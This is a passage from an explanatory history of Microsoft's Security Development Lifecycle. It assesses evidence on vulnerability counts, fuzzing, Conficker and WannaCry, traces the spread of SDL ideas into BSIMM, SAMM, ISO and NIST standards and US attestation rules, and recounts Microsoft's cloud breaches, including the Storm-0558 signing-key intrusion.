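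| Windows Server 2003 has fewer flaws, but people search harder | 387 | 0.160 | 62 |

People might report a smaller share of the flaws because fewer of them have the new product, because they sell what they find, or because the remaining flaws are harder to find. If the SDL's tools had removed the easy flaws, *p* would have fallen for attackers too, and customers would be safer even with *N* almost unchanged. If researchers had not yet examined the new product, the benefit to customers would have been only temporary.

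First-year counts are especially prone to this problem. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied the period between a program's release and its first few reported vulnerabilities. They call the time before the first report a honeymoon and attribute it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the new software. A heavily redesigned product such as IIS 6 would get a longer honeymoon than one made mostly of old code, whether or not its developers had been careful.

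The counts also depend on Microsoft's own rules:

- Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000. Lipner and Howard explain that the company later rated the old bulletins under its new system, so its own staff decided how many of them were "critical" or "important".
- Windows Server 2003 ran Internet Explorer with restricted settings by default, and Microsoft therefore often gave a browser flaw a lower rating on the server than on other versions of Windows. Such a flaw could drop out of the count of serious bulletins without anybody having removed it from the code. The lower rating was fair, since the settings did reduce the danger.
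- One bulletin could cover a single flaw or 14 of them.
- The variants that Microsoft fixed silently never entered the count.

The number of bulletins also fell across the company, from 100 in 2000 to 51 in 2003, so a new product would probably have had fewer even if its code had been no better. Windows 2000 accounted for about 40 percent of the bulletins in its period, and Windows Server 2003 for just under 20 percent. By this rough measure the newer system still did much better, but the drop is about half instead of 78 percent. This adjustment may understate the improvement, because the security pushes could have caused some of the general decline.

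### Whether products run out of flaws

It is possible in principle to separate *N* from *p* by following one version of a program for years. Suppose the version starts with *N* flaws, each fix removes one without adding another, and the chance that somebody finds any particular flaw in a given month is *b*. The expected number of discoveries per month, *t* months after release, is

rate = N b e^(−bt)

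The speed at which discoveries decline gives *b*, and the number of discoveries then gives *N*. If discoveries don't decline, there are so many flaws that finding a few doesn't noticeably slow discovery.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla tested whether the rate of vulnerability discovery fell over time in four operating systems. For Windows NT 4.0, released in 1996, he had 111 vulnerabilities from ICAT, a US government index. The trend was slightly upward, by 0.06 discoveries a quarter, but the margin of error was much larger than that. The data were too irregular for his software to fit an exponential curve. He also found no clear decline for Solaris, FreeBSD or Red Hat Linux, so he could not rule out that the rate of discovery stays constant for years.

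Rescorla's conclusion cast doubt on hunting for flaws after release, since each announced fix shows attackers how to exploit the flaw and may leave the product about as vulnerable as before. It was not evidence against the SDL, which Microsoft had not applied to NT 4.0. If anything, it supported the SDL's emphasis on removing flaws before release.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter suspected that the public databases were too imprecise for this purpose, because the databases often omitted older affected versions and so made flaws look younger than they were. In *Milk or Wine*, they studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first. They checked old versions of the source code by hand to find when each of 140 vulnerabilities had entered it. Of these, 87 were already there in May 1998, the start of the 7.5-year study period. People reported 58 of these older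 flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second.

The decline was statistically significant but slow. Half of the reported old flaws took more than two and a half years to surface. Only one of seven reliability models fitted well, and it suggested that people had found about 68 percent of the old flaws by the end of the study, which would leave roughly 40. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how many people were searching or how skilled they were, so they could not fully separate *N* from *p* either.

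The OpenBSD result provides a rough check on Microsoft's figures for SQL Server, because SQL Server 2000 would have become older and better tested over those 30 months with or without a security push. In the OpenBSD model, the expected rate of reports fell from 0.051 to 0.024 a day over 7.5 years, or about 12 percent every 15 months on average. At that pace, SQL Server's bulletins would have fallen from 13 to 11 or 12, but they fell to three. If Rescorla was right and rates don't decline, age explains none of the fall. Either way, most of it came from something else that happened in early 2003. The service pack is the obvious candidate, though researchers may also have moved on to other products after Slammer.

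Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, but today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the project behind Firefox, and smaller numbers for two server programs. For Mozilla, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people committing them. This might mean that there were many flaws to find and the number fixed depended on how many people were available to work on them, or that an increase in reports brought in more people to fix the flaws.

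None of these studies tested the SDL. A good test would have had to compare similar products from teams that did and did not follow the process, but hardly any comparable teams at Microsoft were exempt.

### Fuzzing old and new versions of Office

*Fuzzmarking* (Kaminsky, 2011) describes an experiment that partly avoided the problem. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky, with Adam Cecchetti and Mike Eddington of Deja Vu Security, fuzzed old and new versions of the same programs instead of waiting for people to report flaws, so the newer versions did not benefit from having had fewer people look at them. They tested versions of Microsoft Office from 2003, 2007 and 2010, versions of its free competitor OpenOffice from around the same dates, and three PDF readers, and recorded 175,334 crashes in all.

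Many crashes have the same cause, and an attacker can use only some of them to take over a computer, so the number that looked exploitable matters more than the total. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner reported that this number fell 94 percent, from 126 for Office 2003 to 7 for Office 2010. According to Linux Today's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Office and OpenOffice compared*, Will Dormann of CERT independently found a large fall in Office, to below the level of OpenOffice.

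This is better evidence than the bulletin counts because the researchers controlled how hard they searched. They also had a rough comparison group, since Microsoft did not develop OpenOffice or the PDF readers. Those programs improved too, and Kaminsky described "similar collapses" in the crash rates for PDF files. He had expected this because he hypothesized that software under active attack had improved generally. Some of Office's improvement would therefore probably have happened without the SDL, perhaps because good fuzzing tools had become available to everybody.

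Microsoft had fuzzed Office 2010 heavily before release, which affects what the 94 percent means. According to CWmike's *Microsoft Fuzzing Botnet Finds 1,800 Office Bugs*, the company ran millions of tests on idle office PCs and fixed about 1,800 bugs, not all of them security flaws. Kaminsky's experiment also used fuzzing, so both efforts would have missed flaws that fuzzers rarely trigger. An attacker with a fuzzer would still have had a much harder time with Office 2010 than with Office 2003, and many attackers did use fuzzers.

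Office 2010 also had new defences in front of the code that reads documents. Gallagher (2010), in *Office security engineering BlueHat v9 presentation revisited*, describes a check on each file's structure and Protected View, which displays risky documents in a restricted process. He presents them as protection against bugs that Microsoft's fuzzing had missed. If the check rejected a malformed file, the old parsing code might never have read it, and so would not have crashed on it. This would make users safer but leave the flaw in the code.

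Gerard, a reader of Kaminsky's post, also pointed out that Kaminsky did not say which versions of OpenOffice he had used, and that he tested both packages on the same document formats, although each has its own. Gerard questioned whether the next 100,000 files would give the same result. These points matter a good deal when comparing Office with OpenOffice, but less when comparing Office with its own earlier versions, where the gap is very large. Kaminsky himself wrote that there was "lots that could be going wrong" with the method.

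### Conficker

Howard described the SDL's two aims as "Reduce vulnerabilities, and reduce the severity of what's missed" (quoted in CGISecurity, 2008). Microsoft failed to prevent the flaw behind the Conficker worm but partly succeeded in reducing its severity.

Microsoft learned of the flaw from attacks. A failed attempt to exploit a program often crashes it, and Windows can send Microsoft a report of the crash. Unangst (2017), in *The Inside Story Behind MS08-067*, quotes an insider's account of a system that was screening millions of these reports for signs of attack by September 2008. The system led Microsoft to the flaw, which was in the Server service, the part of Windows that shares files and printers. Attackers could exploit it over the network without logging in, and Microsoft's *Security Research & Defense* (2008) reported that they were already using it against fully patched copies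 of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. Microsoft released an update outside its regular schedule on 23 October, and Conficker appeared about a month later.

Windows Server 2003 had been through the 2002 push and the first Final Security Review, so Howard wrote a post-mortem on why nobody had found the flaw. The flawed code simplifies file paths. For example, it should shorten `\reports\..\budget` to `\budget`, because `..` means "go back up one folder". It does this in a loop that stores the position of the previous backslash and copies the rest of the path to that position. Certain paths made the stored position wrong, so the code copied to the wrong part of the stack, where an attacker could overwrite a return address.

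The SDL had several chances to catch this:

- The developers had used one of the approved copying functions, but the code worked out the size of the destination from the wrong position, so the limit was wrong too.
- Howard thought a person reading the code would have needed a great deal of skill and luck to spot the mistake.
- Microsoft's static analysis tools missed it. The positions change on every pass through the loop, and a tool that warned about all such loops would produce too many false alarms.
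- Fuzzing should have found it, he admitted, and Microsoft set about improving its fuzzers.

The post-mortem is candid, but this list makes the flaw look more surprising than it was. Microsoft had patched another overflow in the same path-handling code in 2006, and its search for variants missed this one.

The mitigations did better, but only on newer versions of Windows. One of them, the GS check, did not help because, as Microsoft (2009) explained, it was not designed for flaws like this one, which gave the attacker too much control over what to overwrite. On Windows 2000, XP and Server 2003, an anonymous attacker who got past any firewall could take over the machine, and Microsoft rated the flaw "critical". Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 contained the same mistake, but by default they required the attacker to log in first. The attacker would also have had to get past data execution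 prevention and ASLR, which loaded each program file at one of 256 possible positions. Microsoft gave the flaw the lower rating of "important" on these versions.

Conficker is good evidence for mitigations because the flaw it exploited was present in old and new versions of Windows but was much less dangerous in the new ones. But it is only one flaw, and other attacks got past the same defences. In 2008 Alexander Sotirov and Mark Dowd showed how an attacker could bypass both data execution prevention and ASLR in Internet Explorer on Vista by using parts of .NET to place code at a predictable address. Microsoft blocked this method in Internet Explorer 8 in March 2009.

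### Old code and WannaCry

The flaw that Conficker exploited was in code that Windows had carried from one version to the next, as was a flaw in animated mouse cursors that attackers exploited in 2007. Microsoft's *How did THAT security vulnerability slip through?* reproduces a post-mortem in which Howard wrote that the cursor code was already in Windows 2000 and "predates the SDL". Vista contained it too. The SDL's reviews covered old code in principle, but new rules are much easier to apply to code that developers are writing than to tens of millions of lines that nobody has touched for years.

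WannaCry is the most damaging example. On 12 May 2017 the worm began encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding payment to restore them. It infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital and health trusts in England. It spread with an exploit called EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency had developed and unknown people had published in April. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, 59 days before the attack began.

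The flaw was in version 1 of SMB, the protocol Windows uses to share files. Part of the code converted lists of file attributes from the format used by OS/2, an operating system from the 1980s. It stored the size of each list as a 32-bit number but changed only the lower 16 bits when correcting it. A size that should have shrunk from 65,536 to 65,373 bytes grew to 130,909 instead, and Windows then copied too much data into a buffer. The SDL required safe arithmetic for such calculations, but only in new code.

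This mistake remained in Vista, Windows 7, Windows 8.1 and Windows 10, all developed under the SDL. By then, almost nobody needed file attributes from OS/2, and few needed version 1 of SMB at all. A Microsoft engineer publicly urged customers to stop using it in 2016, but Windows still installed it by default until the autumn of 2017. The SDL included a rule about turning off features that most users don't need. Applying that rule to SMB version 1 earlier would have protected far more people than another round of code review.

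Microsoft reported that the worm's exploit did not work on Windows 10, and nearly all the infected computers that Kaspersky, a security company, could identify ran Windows 7. The newer system's mitigations partly explain this, but they were not a complete defence. Researchers adapted EternalBlue to an early release of Windows 10 within weeks.

The SDL may have reduced the number of flaws despite WannaCry, since a worm needs only one flaw and no process removes them all. But WannaCry does show that the quality of new code can be a poor guide to the safety of a whole product. Ozment and Schechter found a similar problem with old code in OpenBSD, where at least 61 percent of the code had not changed in 7.5 years and 62 percent of the reported flaws dated from before the study began.

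### Seventy percent, year after year

In February 2019 Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, presented an analysis of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft had fixed since 2006. Each year about 70 percent of them were memory-safety flaws. These are errors that let a program read or write memory it should not, such as the buffer overflows that Code Red, Slammer and Blaster exploited. The share hardly changed over 12 years while Microsoft banned dangerous functions, fuzzed its software and scanned its code.

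The SDL may still have reduced these flaws. If a company cuts its memory-safety flaws from 70 to 35 and its other flaws from 30 to 15, the memory-safety share stays at 70 percent. Outside researchers also rely heavily on fuzzers, which are good at provoking memory errors, so such errors may be over-represented in what they report. But many of the SDL's technical measures specifically targeted memory safety. If they had worked much better than the rest of the process, the share should have fallen.

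The kinds of memory-safety flaw did change. Stack buffer overflows, which GS was meant to stop, had almost disappeared from Miller's data by 2018. Others took their place, including use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Critics had missed this shift for years. In a 2011 mailing-list discussion of the SDL, one participant argued that neither the number nor the types of Microsoft's vulnerabilities had changed much. Christey (2011), in *Microsoft SDL report card*, replied that Microsoft's own vague advisories, which used terms like "memory corruption", led people to assume it was always "the same old problem".

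This pattern suggests that the SDL was effective against particular mistakes that its tools could detect, but that programmers working in C and C++ kept making others. Microsoft drew a similar conclusion in July 2019, when its security response centre recommended languages such as Rust, which rule out most memory-safety flaws before a program can run. This was a significant change of emphasis from the SDL, under which developers were expected to avoid errors and reviewers to catch them.

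### Fewer exploits

The evidence that attackers found the remaining flaws harder to exploit is stronger than the evidence that there were fewer flaws. Known exploits for remote attacks fell by more than two thirds between 2010 and 2013. In Miller's figures, which run to 2018, the number of vulnerabilities Microsoft fixed each year rose steeply, but it became uncommon for anybody to release an exploit within 30 days of a patch. Most of the flaws that attackers did exploit were zero-days, which they tended to use against selected targets.

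Vulnerability counts of the kind Howard and Lipner used in 2004 and 2005 later rose, which taken alone would imply that Microsoft's software was getting worse. By then, however, more people were searching for flaws, with better tools and often for money, and Microsoft had more products. Because counts depend on these factors as well as on how secure the software is, the early falls and the later rise are both hard to interpret, and it would be inconsistent to credit the SDL for the falls but attribute the rise to other causes.

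Counts of exploits are also an imperfect measure, because Microsoft can only count the exploits that somebody detects, and attackers who choose their targets carefully are hard to catch. Mitigations were also not the only reason for the decline. Faster updates made exploits for patched flaws less worthwhile, and attackers could turn to other companies' software. Lipner told eWeek in 2005 that attackers would "look elsewhere" as Microsoft's products improved, and gave this as a reason for other developers to adopt the SDL.

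Other companies' programs were often less well protected. For its progress report on the SDL from 2004 to 2010, Microsoft (2011) examined 41 popular applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Growing threats to applications highlight need for secure development, says Microsoft*, 34 percent fully supported ASLR, 46 percent partially and 20 percent not at all. Dark Reading's *Most Windows Applications Use Microsoft's DEP* reports that 70 percent of browser plug-ins did not use ASLR. One such plug-in can undo the protection for the whole browser, because an attacker who knows where the plug-in's code is can build an attack from pieces of it. For several years afterwards, criminals who wanted to infect computers through browsers concentrated on Adobe's Flash and Oracle's Java, plug-ins that Microsoft could not put through a Final Security Review.

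## 2008 to 2026: how the lifecycle entered industry standards

Microsoft began urging other companies to adopt the SDL in September 2005, because it expected attackers to turn to their programs. At a developers' conference that month, Lipner recommended four parts of it, according to eWeek: threat modeling, security testing, a final security review and a plan for responding to reported flaws. Later standards kept three of these, but most weakened or dropped the final review.

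### Routes out of Microsoft

Shostack lists three books by Microsoft staff that appeared between 2001 and 2006: *Writing Secure Code*, which had a second edition within a year; *Threat Modeling*, by Frank Swiderski and Window Snyder; and Howard and Lipner's book on the SDL. Microsoft released the SDL to the public in 2007. Microsoft's simplified version of 2010 set out what a firm should do "in order to claim compliance" with the SDL. To persuade managers, Microsoft cited an estimate by the Aberdeen Group, a research firm, that dealing with one security incident cost about $300,000 on average. The estimate did not show how many incidents the SDL would prevent.

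Former employees also took the methods to other organizations. Snyder went to Mozilla in 2006 and later to Apple, and Shostack now teaches threat modeling to other companies. The consultant whose customers all turned out to have insecure designs had spent 12 years in Microsoft's product groups and its SDL team, according to Microsoft.

Lipner went on to run SAFECode, an association that Microsoft founded in 2007 with EMC, Juniper Networks, SAP and Symantec. Its members compare their practices and publish joint guides. Microsoft's competitors could probably adopt these guides more comfortably than a process with Microsoft's name on it.

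Contracts reached firms that had no interest in any of this, because Microsoft and other large buyers demanded secure practices from their suppliers.

### BSIMM and SAMM

The Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM, is a survey of what companies do about software security. McGraw's *BSIMM* dates the first study, which he wrote with Sammy Migues and Brian Chess, to 2009. That study covered nine firms, including Microsoft, Google and Adobe. Assessors interview a firm's staff and record which of more than 120 activities the firm carries out. The firm can then compare itself with the others. An activity's level, from one to three, reflects how common it is, not how well it works. McGraw stresses that BSIMM is not a "how to" guide. He had published his own method before the study, so the SDL was not BSIMM's only predecessor.

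The Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) sets out what firms should do to make their software secure. Pravir Chandra, a security consultant, published it in 2009, and OWASP, a software security non-profit, maintains it. The current version has 15 practices with three levels each. In threat modeling, for example, a team at level one brainstorms with a simple checklist. At level two, the whole company uses a standard method, with training and tools, and at level three it keeps improving and automating that method.

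Under SAMM, a firm scores itself and chooses the level it wants to reach. This suits small firms much better than the full SDL does, but it also lets a firm stay at level one indefinitely. An older version of SAMM placed release gates, its closest equivalent to the SDL's Final Security Review, at level three.

### Adoption in the latest BSIMM

Black Duck (2026), the security company that now runs BSIMM, based the sixteenth edition on 111 organisations with 223,700 developers, an average of about 2,000 each. The table shows how many of these organisations carried out activities related to the SDL.

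| Activity | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Security checkpoints during development | 100 | 90% |
| Automated code review tools | 95 | 86% |
| Penetration tests by outsiders | 95 | 86% |
| Enforced checkpoints, with exceptions tracked | 71 | 64% |
| Security sign-off before release | 62 | 56% |
| Security terms in all vendor contracts | 61 | 55% |
| Design review of high-risk applications | 51 | 46% |
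| Analysis of designs by a defined process, such as STRIDE | 35 | 32% |
| Fuzzing tailored to the firm's own programs | 28 | 25% |

Microsoft's security team had ranked threat modeling first and considered penetration testing a poor way to find flaws. The firms in BSIMM are much more likely to do penetration testing than threat modeling. One likely reason is that a firm can buy a penetration test or a scanner, whereas analysing a design takes its own engineers' time.

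Under BSIMM's definition of sign-off, the person who signs can be the head of the business unit that wants to ship. Probably only some of the 56 percent of firms with sign-off have a reviewer who is independent of the product, so the figure doesn't establish that the Final Security Review has survived in many companies.

These shares do not represent the software industry. The participants are large firms that chose to take part in an assessment Black Duck sells, so they probably care more about security than most firms. VentureBeat's *90% of orgs have software security checkpoints in their software development lifecycle* reports that an earlier edition also found checkpoints at 90 percent of participating firms.

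The trends are even weaker evidence, because firms join and leave between editions and Black Duck announced percentage increases without the underlying counts. For example, Black Duck reported a 10 percent rise in firms that add custom rules to their code review tools to catch problems in AI-written code. Only 29 firms used custom rules at all, so if the 10 percent refers to the number of firms, the increase was about three firms.

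BSIMM also doesn't measure results. When the study covered about 120 firms, eWeek noted that nobody knew the precise relationship between success in BSIMM and preventing data breaches. A large bank may do more about security because more people attack it, so comparing breaches at firms with high and low scores would not settle the question. McGraw said no firm had ever done every activity, and he did not advise anyone to try.

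### ISO/IEC 27034 and IEC 62443-4-1

The first part of ISO/IEC 27034, an international standard for application security, appeared in 2011. An organisation that follows the standard keeps a library of approved controls, each of which pairs a security activity with a way to check that it was done. For each application, managers choose a target level of trust, the team applies the controls for that level, and reviewers check whether the application reached it. An annex uses the SDL as a worked example, and Microsoft declared in 2013 that its process conformed to the standard. Because each organisation chooses its own controls, two firms can conform while doing very different amounts of work.

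IEC 62443-4-1, published in 2018, is much more specific. Its 47 requirements, in eight groups, apply to companies that make industrial control systems, such as the controllers that run pumps in a waterworks. A manufacturer must have a process to ensure that it addresses known security issues before releasing a product. The standard also specifies how independent certain testers must be from the developers.

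This is closer to the Final Security Review than anything in SAMM's lower levels is. Outside bodies certify manufacturers, so a water company can ask for a certificate in its contracts. However, the manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier, and Anderson objected to the same arrangement in the Common Criteria.

### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published the first version of its Secure Software Development Framework in 2020. NIST lists version 1.1 (February 2022) and a 2024 supplement for generative AI as final. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) proposed the next revision in December 2025, and NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026.

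The framework has four groups of practices: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. Each practice consists of tasks, with optional examples and references to older documents. Booth and colleagues write that they introduce no new practices. They cite numbered items from the SDL throughout, along with five SAFECode guides. For firms that don't know where to start, they suggest Microsoft's simplified SDL and two publications by Lipner, one co-written.

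The table sets five SDL practices beside the closest tasks in the draft.

| SDL practice | Closest NIST task | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Security training every year | PO.2.2: training for each role | The firm decides how often |
| A bug bar that teams may not relax | PO.4.1: criteria for security checks | No rule against relaxing them |
| Threat models approved by a developer, a tester and a program manager | PW.1.1: some form of risk modeling | No set method or approvers |
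| At least 500,000 malformed files for each file reader | PW.8.2: tests of the running program | Fuzzing is one of ten optional examples |
| Final Security Review | PW.2.1: a check of the design by someone who did not work on it, or by an automated process | Covers the design, and nobody has to approve the release |

The largest loss from Microsoft's process is the reviewer who could stop a release. Some of NIST's examples come close to providing one, such as recording approvals and rejections or making a single leader accountable for releases. But the examples are optional, so a firm can carry out every task and still let the manager responsible for the deadline decide when to ship.

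Before NIST dropped the review, Microsoft had already left it out of the 12-item list of SDL practices that it offered to other organisations, which NIST used for its references. NIST also wanted a framework that organisations of any size could use, and small firms can't staff a separate review team.

The framework also covers threats that the 2005 SDL largely ignored. Lipner and Howard were mainly concerned with mistakes by Microsoft's own developers, while NIST also asks firms to protect the computers on which they build software and to record where each component came from. The 2025 draft adds staged releases and a way to undo a bad update, which could have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024. It also suggests using programming languages that eliminate whole classes of flaw, as Microsoft's response centre did in 2019.

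### Attestation to the US government

In 2019, attackers broke into SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and in 2020 they hid a back door in its updates. Thousands of customers, including US government agencies, installed the updates. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which required NIST to write guidance on secure development and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make agencies follow it.

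In September 2022, OMB issued memorandum M-22-18, which required agencies to obtain a statement from each software producer that it followed NIST's guidance. Crowell & Moring's *Going Hard on Software* gives the deadlines as 270 days for critical software and 365 days for everything else. Agencies could also ask for a software bill of materials.

The government released the standard form for the statements in March 2024, about six months after the last of its original deadlines. The chief executive or an employee who could bind the company had to sign it. By then, a second memorandum, M-23-16, had clarified that only the producer of the finished product had to attest, as Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains. If a supplier could not attest, the agency had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product.

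The attestation requirement did not last. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, Biden ordered officials to start writing it into the government's general purchasing rules. The Trump administration withdrew that instruction, and according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), many in the industry took the withdrawal as a sign that the requirement itself would end.

On 23 January 2026, OMB's director, Russell Vought, cancelled both memoranda. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) makes each agency head responsible for deciding what assurance to demand. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware. They may use the old form, ask for a bill of materials or refer suppliers to the NIST framework, but none of these is compulsory, so no government-wide rule requires suppliers to attest that they follow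 the framework. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, places legal duties on vendors.

### Whether attestation was only paperwork

Vought called the old rules "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He was right that they were unproven, since the government had not shown that suppliers who signed the form had fewer vulnerabilities. Suppliers also assessed themselves, so a firm with a careless two-page threat model could truthfully say that it did risk modeling.

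Synopsys, which ran BSIMM before Black Duck, linked the requirement to a 22 percent increase in firms producing bills of materials and a 67 percent increase in firms scanning their code repositories for outside components. Both help a firm quickly find which of its products are affected when a flaw turns up in a widely used component. But a firm could also produce the list for the government and never look at it again, and BSIMM's figures don't show whether firms use the lists.

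In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner replies that the form was not especially burdensome. A company with a mature security programme already had the necessary records and only had to state that it followed the practices, without describing them in a document. One statement was also valid for the whole government. If every agency writes its own requirements, suppliers must prepare a separate package for each. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) likewise expects more uncertainty for suppliers. Lipner's main complaint was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices.

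His reply is convincing on cost, at least for the established vendors that SAFECode represents, but less convincing on benefit. If firms with mature programmes already met nearly all the requirements, the form changed little for them, and most of the improvement had to come from weaker firms. Those firms were also the most tempted to sign without doing the work. The executive's signature gave them some reason to check first, because a false statement to the government can be a crime.

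Vought offers no evidence that separate decisions by each agency will work better. An agency could now ask for more than the form did, such as proof that somebody outside the product team had the power to stop the release. But the agency would need staff who can judge the supplier's answer, and Lipner points out that agencies have few people with that expertise.

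## 2014 to 2026: Microsoft's cloud breaches and the Secure Future Initiative

In September 2014, while other organisations were still adopting the SDL, Microsoft broke up the Trustworthy Computing group that ran it. About 2,100 people lost their jobs in the layoffs, including an undisclosed number from the group, according to RCPmag's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014). The group's remaining staff moved to the Cloud and Enterprise division or the legal department. Threatpost wrote that the decision surprised many security specialists.

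Scott Charney, who led the group, wrote in a post for Microsoft (2014) that he had designed the change himself. He thought that processes built for boxed products on a three-year cycle were no longer enough, and that his staff would have more influence inside the cloud division. They kept company-wide responsibility for the SDL. A commentator in eWeek's *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* agreed that product teams find security staff less frustrating when they work together from the start.

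These were reasonable arguments, but the Final Security Review had depended on reviewers who did not answer to the people trying to ship the product. The reorganisation put the team behind the SDL in the division that built Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which was far behind Amazon's. Nobody has shown that this caused the failures that followed.

### Tokens and signing keys

In the cloud, Microsoft runs the servers that customers once had to configure and patch themselves. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, wrote for Microsoft in 2022 that the company therefore had to both write and operate software securely. Customers no longer leave their servers unpatched for weeks, as many did before Code Red, but one mistake by Microsoft can expose every customer.

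Login systems are especially sensitive. When someone logs in, the identity system issues a token, a short digital statement of who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. A service such as email checks the signature and lets the user in without seeing the password. Anyone who steals the signing key can forge a token for any user the key covers, without a password or a code from the user's phone. Fuzzing and banning unsafe functions do not prevent this kind of forgery.

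### Andrew Harris's warning

In June 2024 ProPublica published the account of Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft security specialist who had warned the company about forged tokens. While investigating a break-in in 2016, he studied AD FS, a program that companies ran on their own servers so that staff could log in once for both office and cloud software. An intruder who took over an AD FS server could copy its signing key and forge tokens for the cloud accounts of the company that ran it. Harris wanted Microsoft to tell customers to turn off the single login until it had a permanent fix.

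The response centre declined to act, because the attacker would first have to break into the customer's own server. Harris says a product manager also objected that a public warning would alert attackers and that the change would stop federal employees from using their mandatory smart cards to reach the cloud. Microsoft was hoping for a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract at the time. The change would also have removed an advantage Microsoft had over Okta, a competing login service.

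The security company CyberArk published the technique in 2017. Harris left in August 2020, and four months later it emerged that the Russian attackers behind the SolarWinds break-in had used forged tokens to steal data from US agencies. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the single login.

Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It replied that its assessment had been reviewed several times and "was aligned with the industry consensus". CyberArk recalls that other researchers were dismissive too, which gives this some support. Harris now works for a competitor, CrowdStrike. The account of Microsoft's business motives rests largely on his memory of private conversations, though three colleagues remember his complaints from the time. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the attackers had used the technique in only 15 percent of the 60 cases the company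 then knew about.

Former members of the response centre told ProPublica that product managers' pay depended on new features. Nate Warfield, who joined the centre in 2016, said that people in Azure earned promotions for "the next new shiny thing" and not for fixing security bugs. Anderson's 2001 explanation fits this well, because Microsoft was again racing a competitor for customers who would find it hard to leave, this time in the cloud.

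### The Exchange Online intrusion

In May 2023, attackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email in Exchange Online, its cloud mail service. Investigators link them to the Chinese government. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and private experts. The attack depended on several failures:

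1. Microsoft created a key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. It meant to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed this. Later that year it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether, because replacing them by hand had led to a major outage. It had no system to warn staff that a key was getting old.
2. The attackers obtained the key. Microsoft had not found out how by the time the Board finished its review.
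3. Company accounts used different keys, so the stolen one should have worked only on consumer mail. But Microsoft had begun listing both sets of keys in one place, at customers' request, and had not properly updated the code that programs used to check tokens. Exchange Online accepted a valid signature from either set.
4. The attackers forged tokens for the people they wanted to spy on, and Exchange Online let them in.

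The attackers could have opened almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. They chose to break into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The attackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Threat modeling should catch failures like the third, in which a consumer token crossed a trust boundary into company mail. The first was an operational failure. The Board points out that automatic replacement would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023, but the attackers might then have stolen a newer key, because nobody knows how they got the 2016 one.

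The State Department discovered the intrusion. It paid for a premium licence that recorded access to mailboxes, and its staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access. The Commerce Department had no such licence, so it could not examine mailbox activity from before Microsoft turned the logging on.

Microsoft blocked the forged tokens within weeks and investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft. On 6 September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory, which the attackers had reached through an engineer's account in 2021. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of the key in any such dump, and it told the Board so in November. It did not correct the public statement until 12 March 2024, which left customers believing for six months that Microsoft knew how the attackers got in and had closed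 the gap.

### The Russian intrusion

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that another group, Midnight Blizzard, had broken into its corporate email. The US government attributes the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers had guessed the password of an old test account, which did not have multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity), according to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*. An old application connected to the account had wide access to Microsoft's email. Microsoft had left the application in place with far too much power, as it had with the stolen key. In March the company said the group had also reached some of its source code and internal systems.

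### The Board's findings

The Board concluded that the Exchange Online intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It criticised Microsoft for ceasing to replace keys, failing to notice the theft and being slow to correct its public statements about the incident. It also found that Microsoft had let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect to its network in 2021 with a laptop that Storm-0558 had already compromised.

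The comparison with other cloud providers is the most persuasive part of the Board's report. Attackers linked to Storm-0558 had broken into Google in 2009, and Google redesigned its login systems afterwards. Where possible, it now replaces its keys automatically and records every token it issues, so a forged token has no matching record. Amazon and Oracle limit the damage from a breach in other ways, for instance by giving each customer separate keys. The Board took these descriptions from the companies, and no provider necessarily used every protection the Board recommended. But the comparison shows that better designs were practical and that Microsoft had had over a decade to adopt one.

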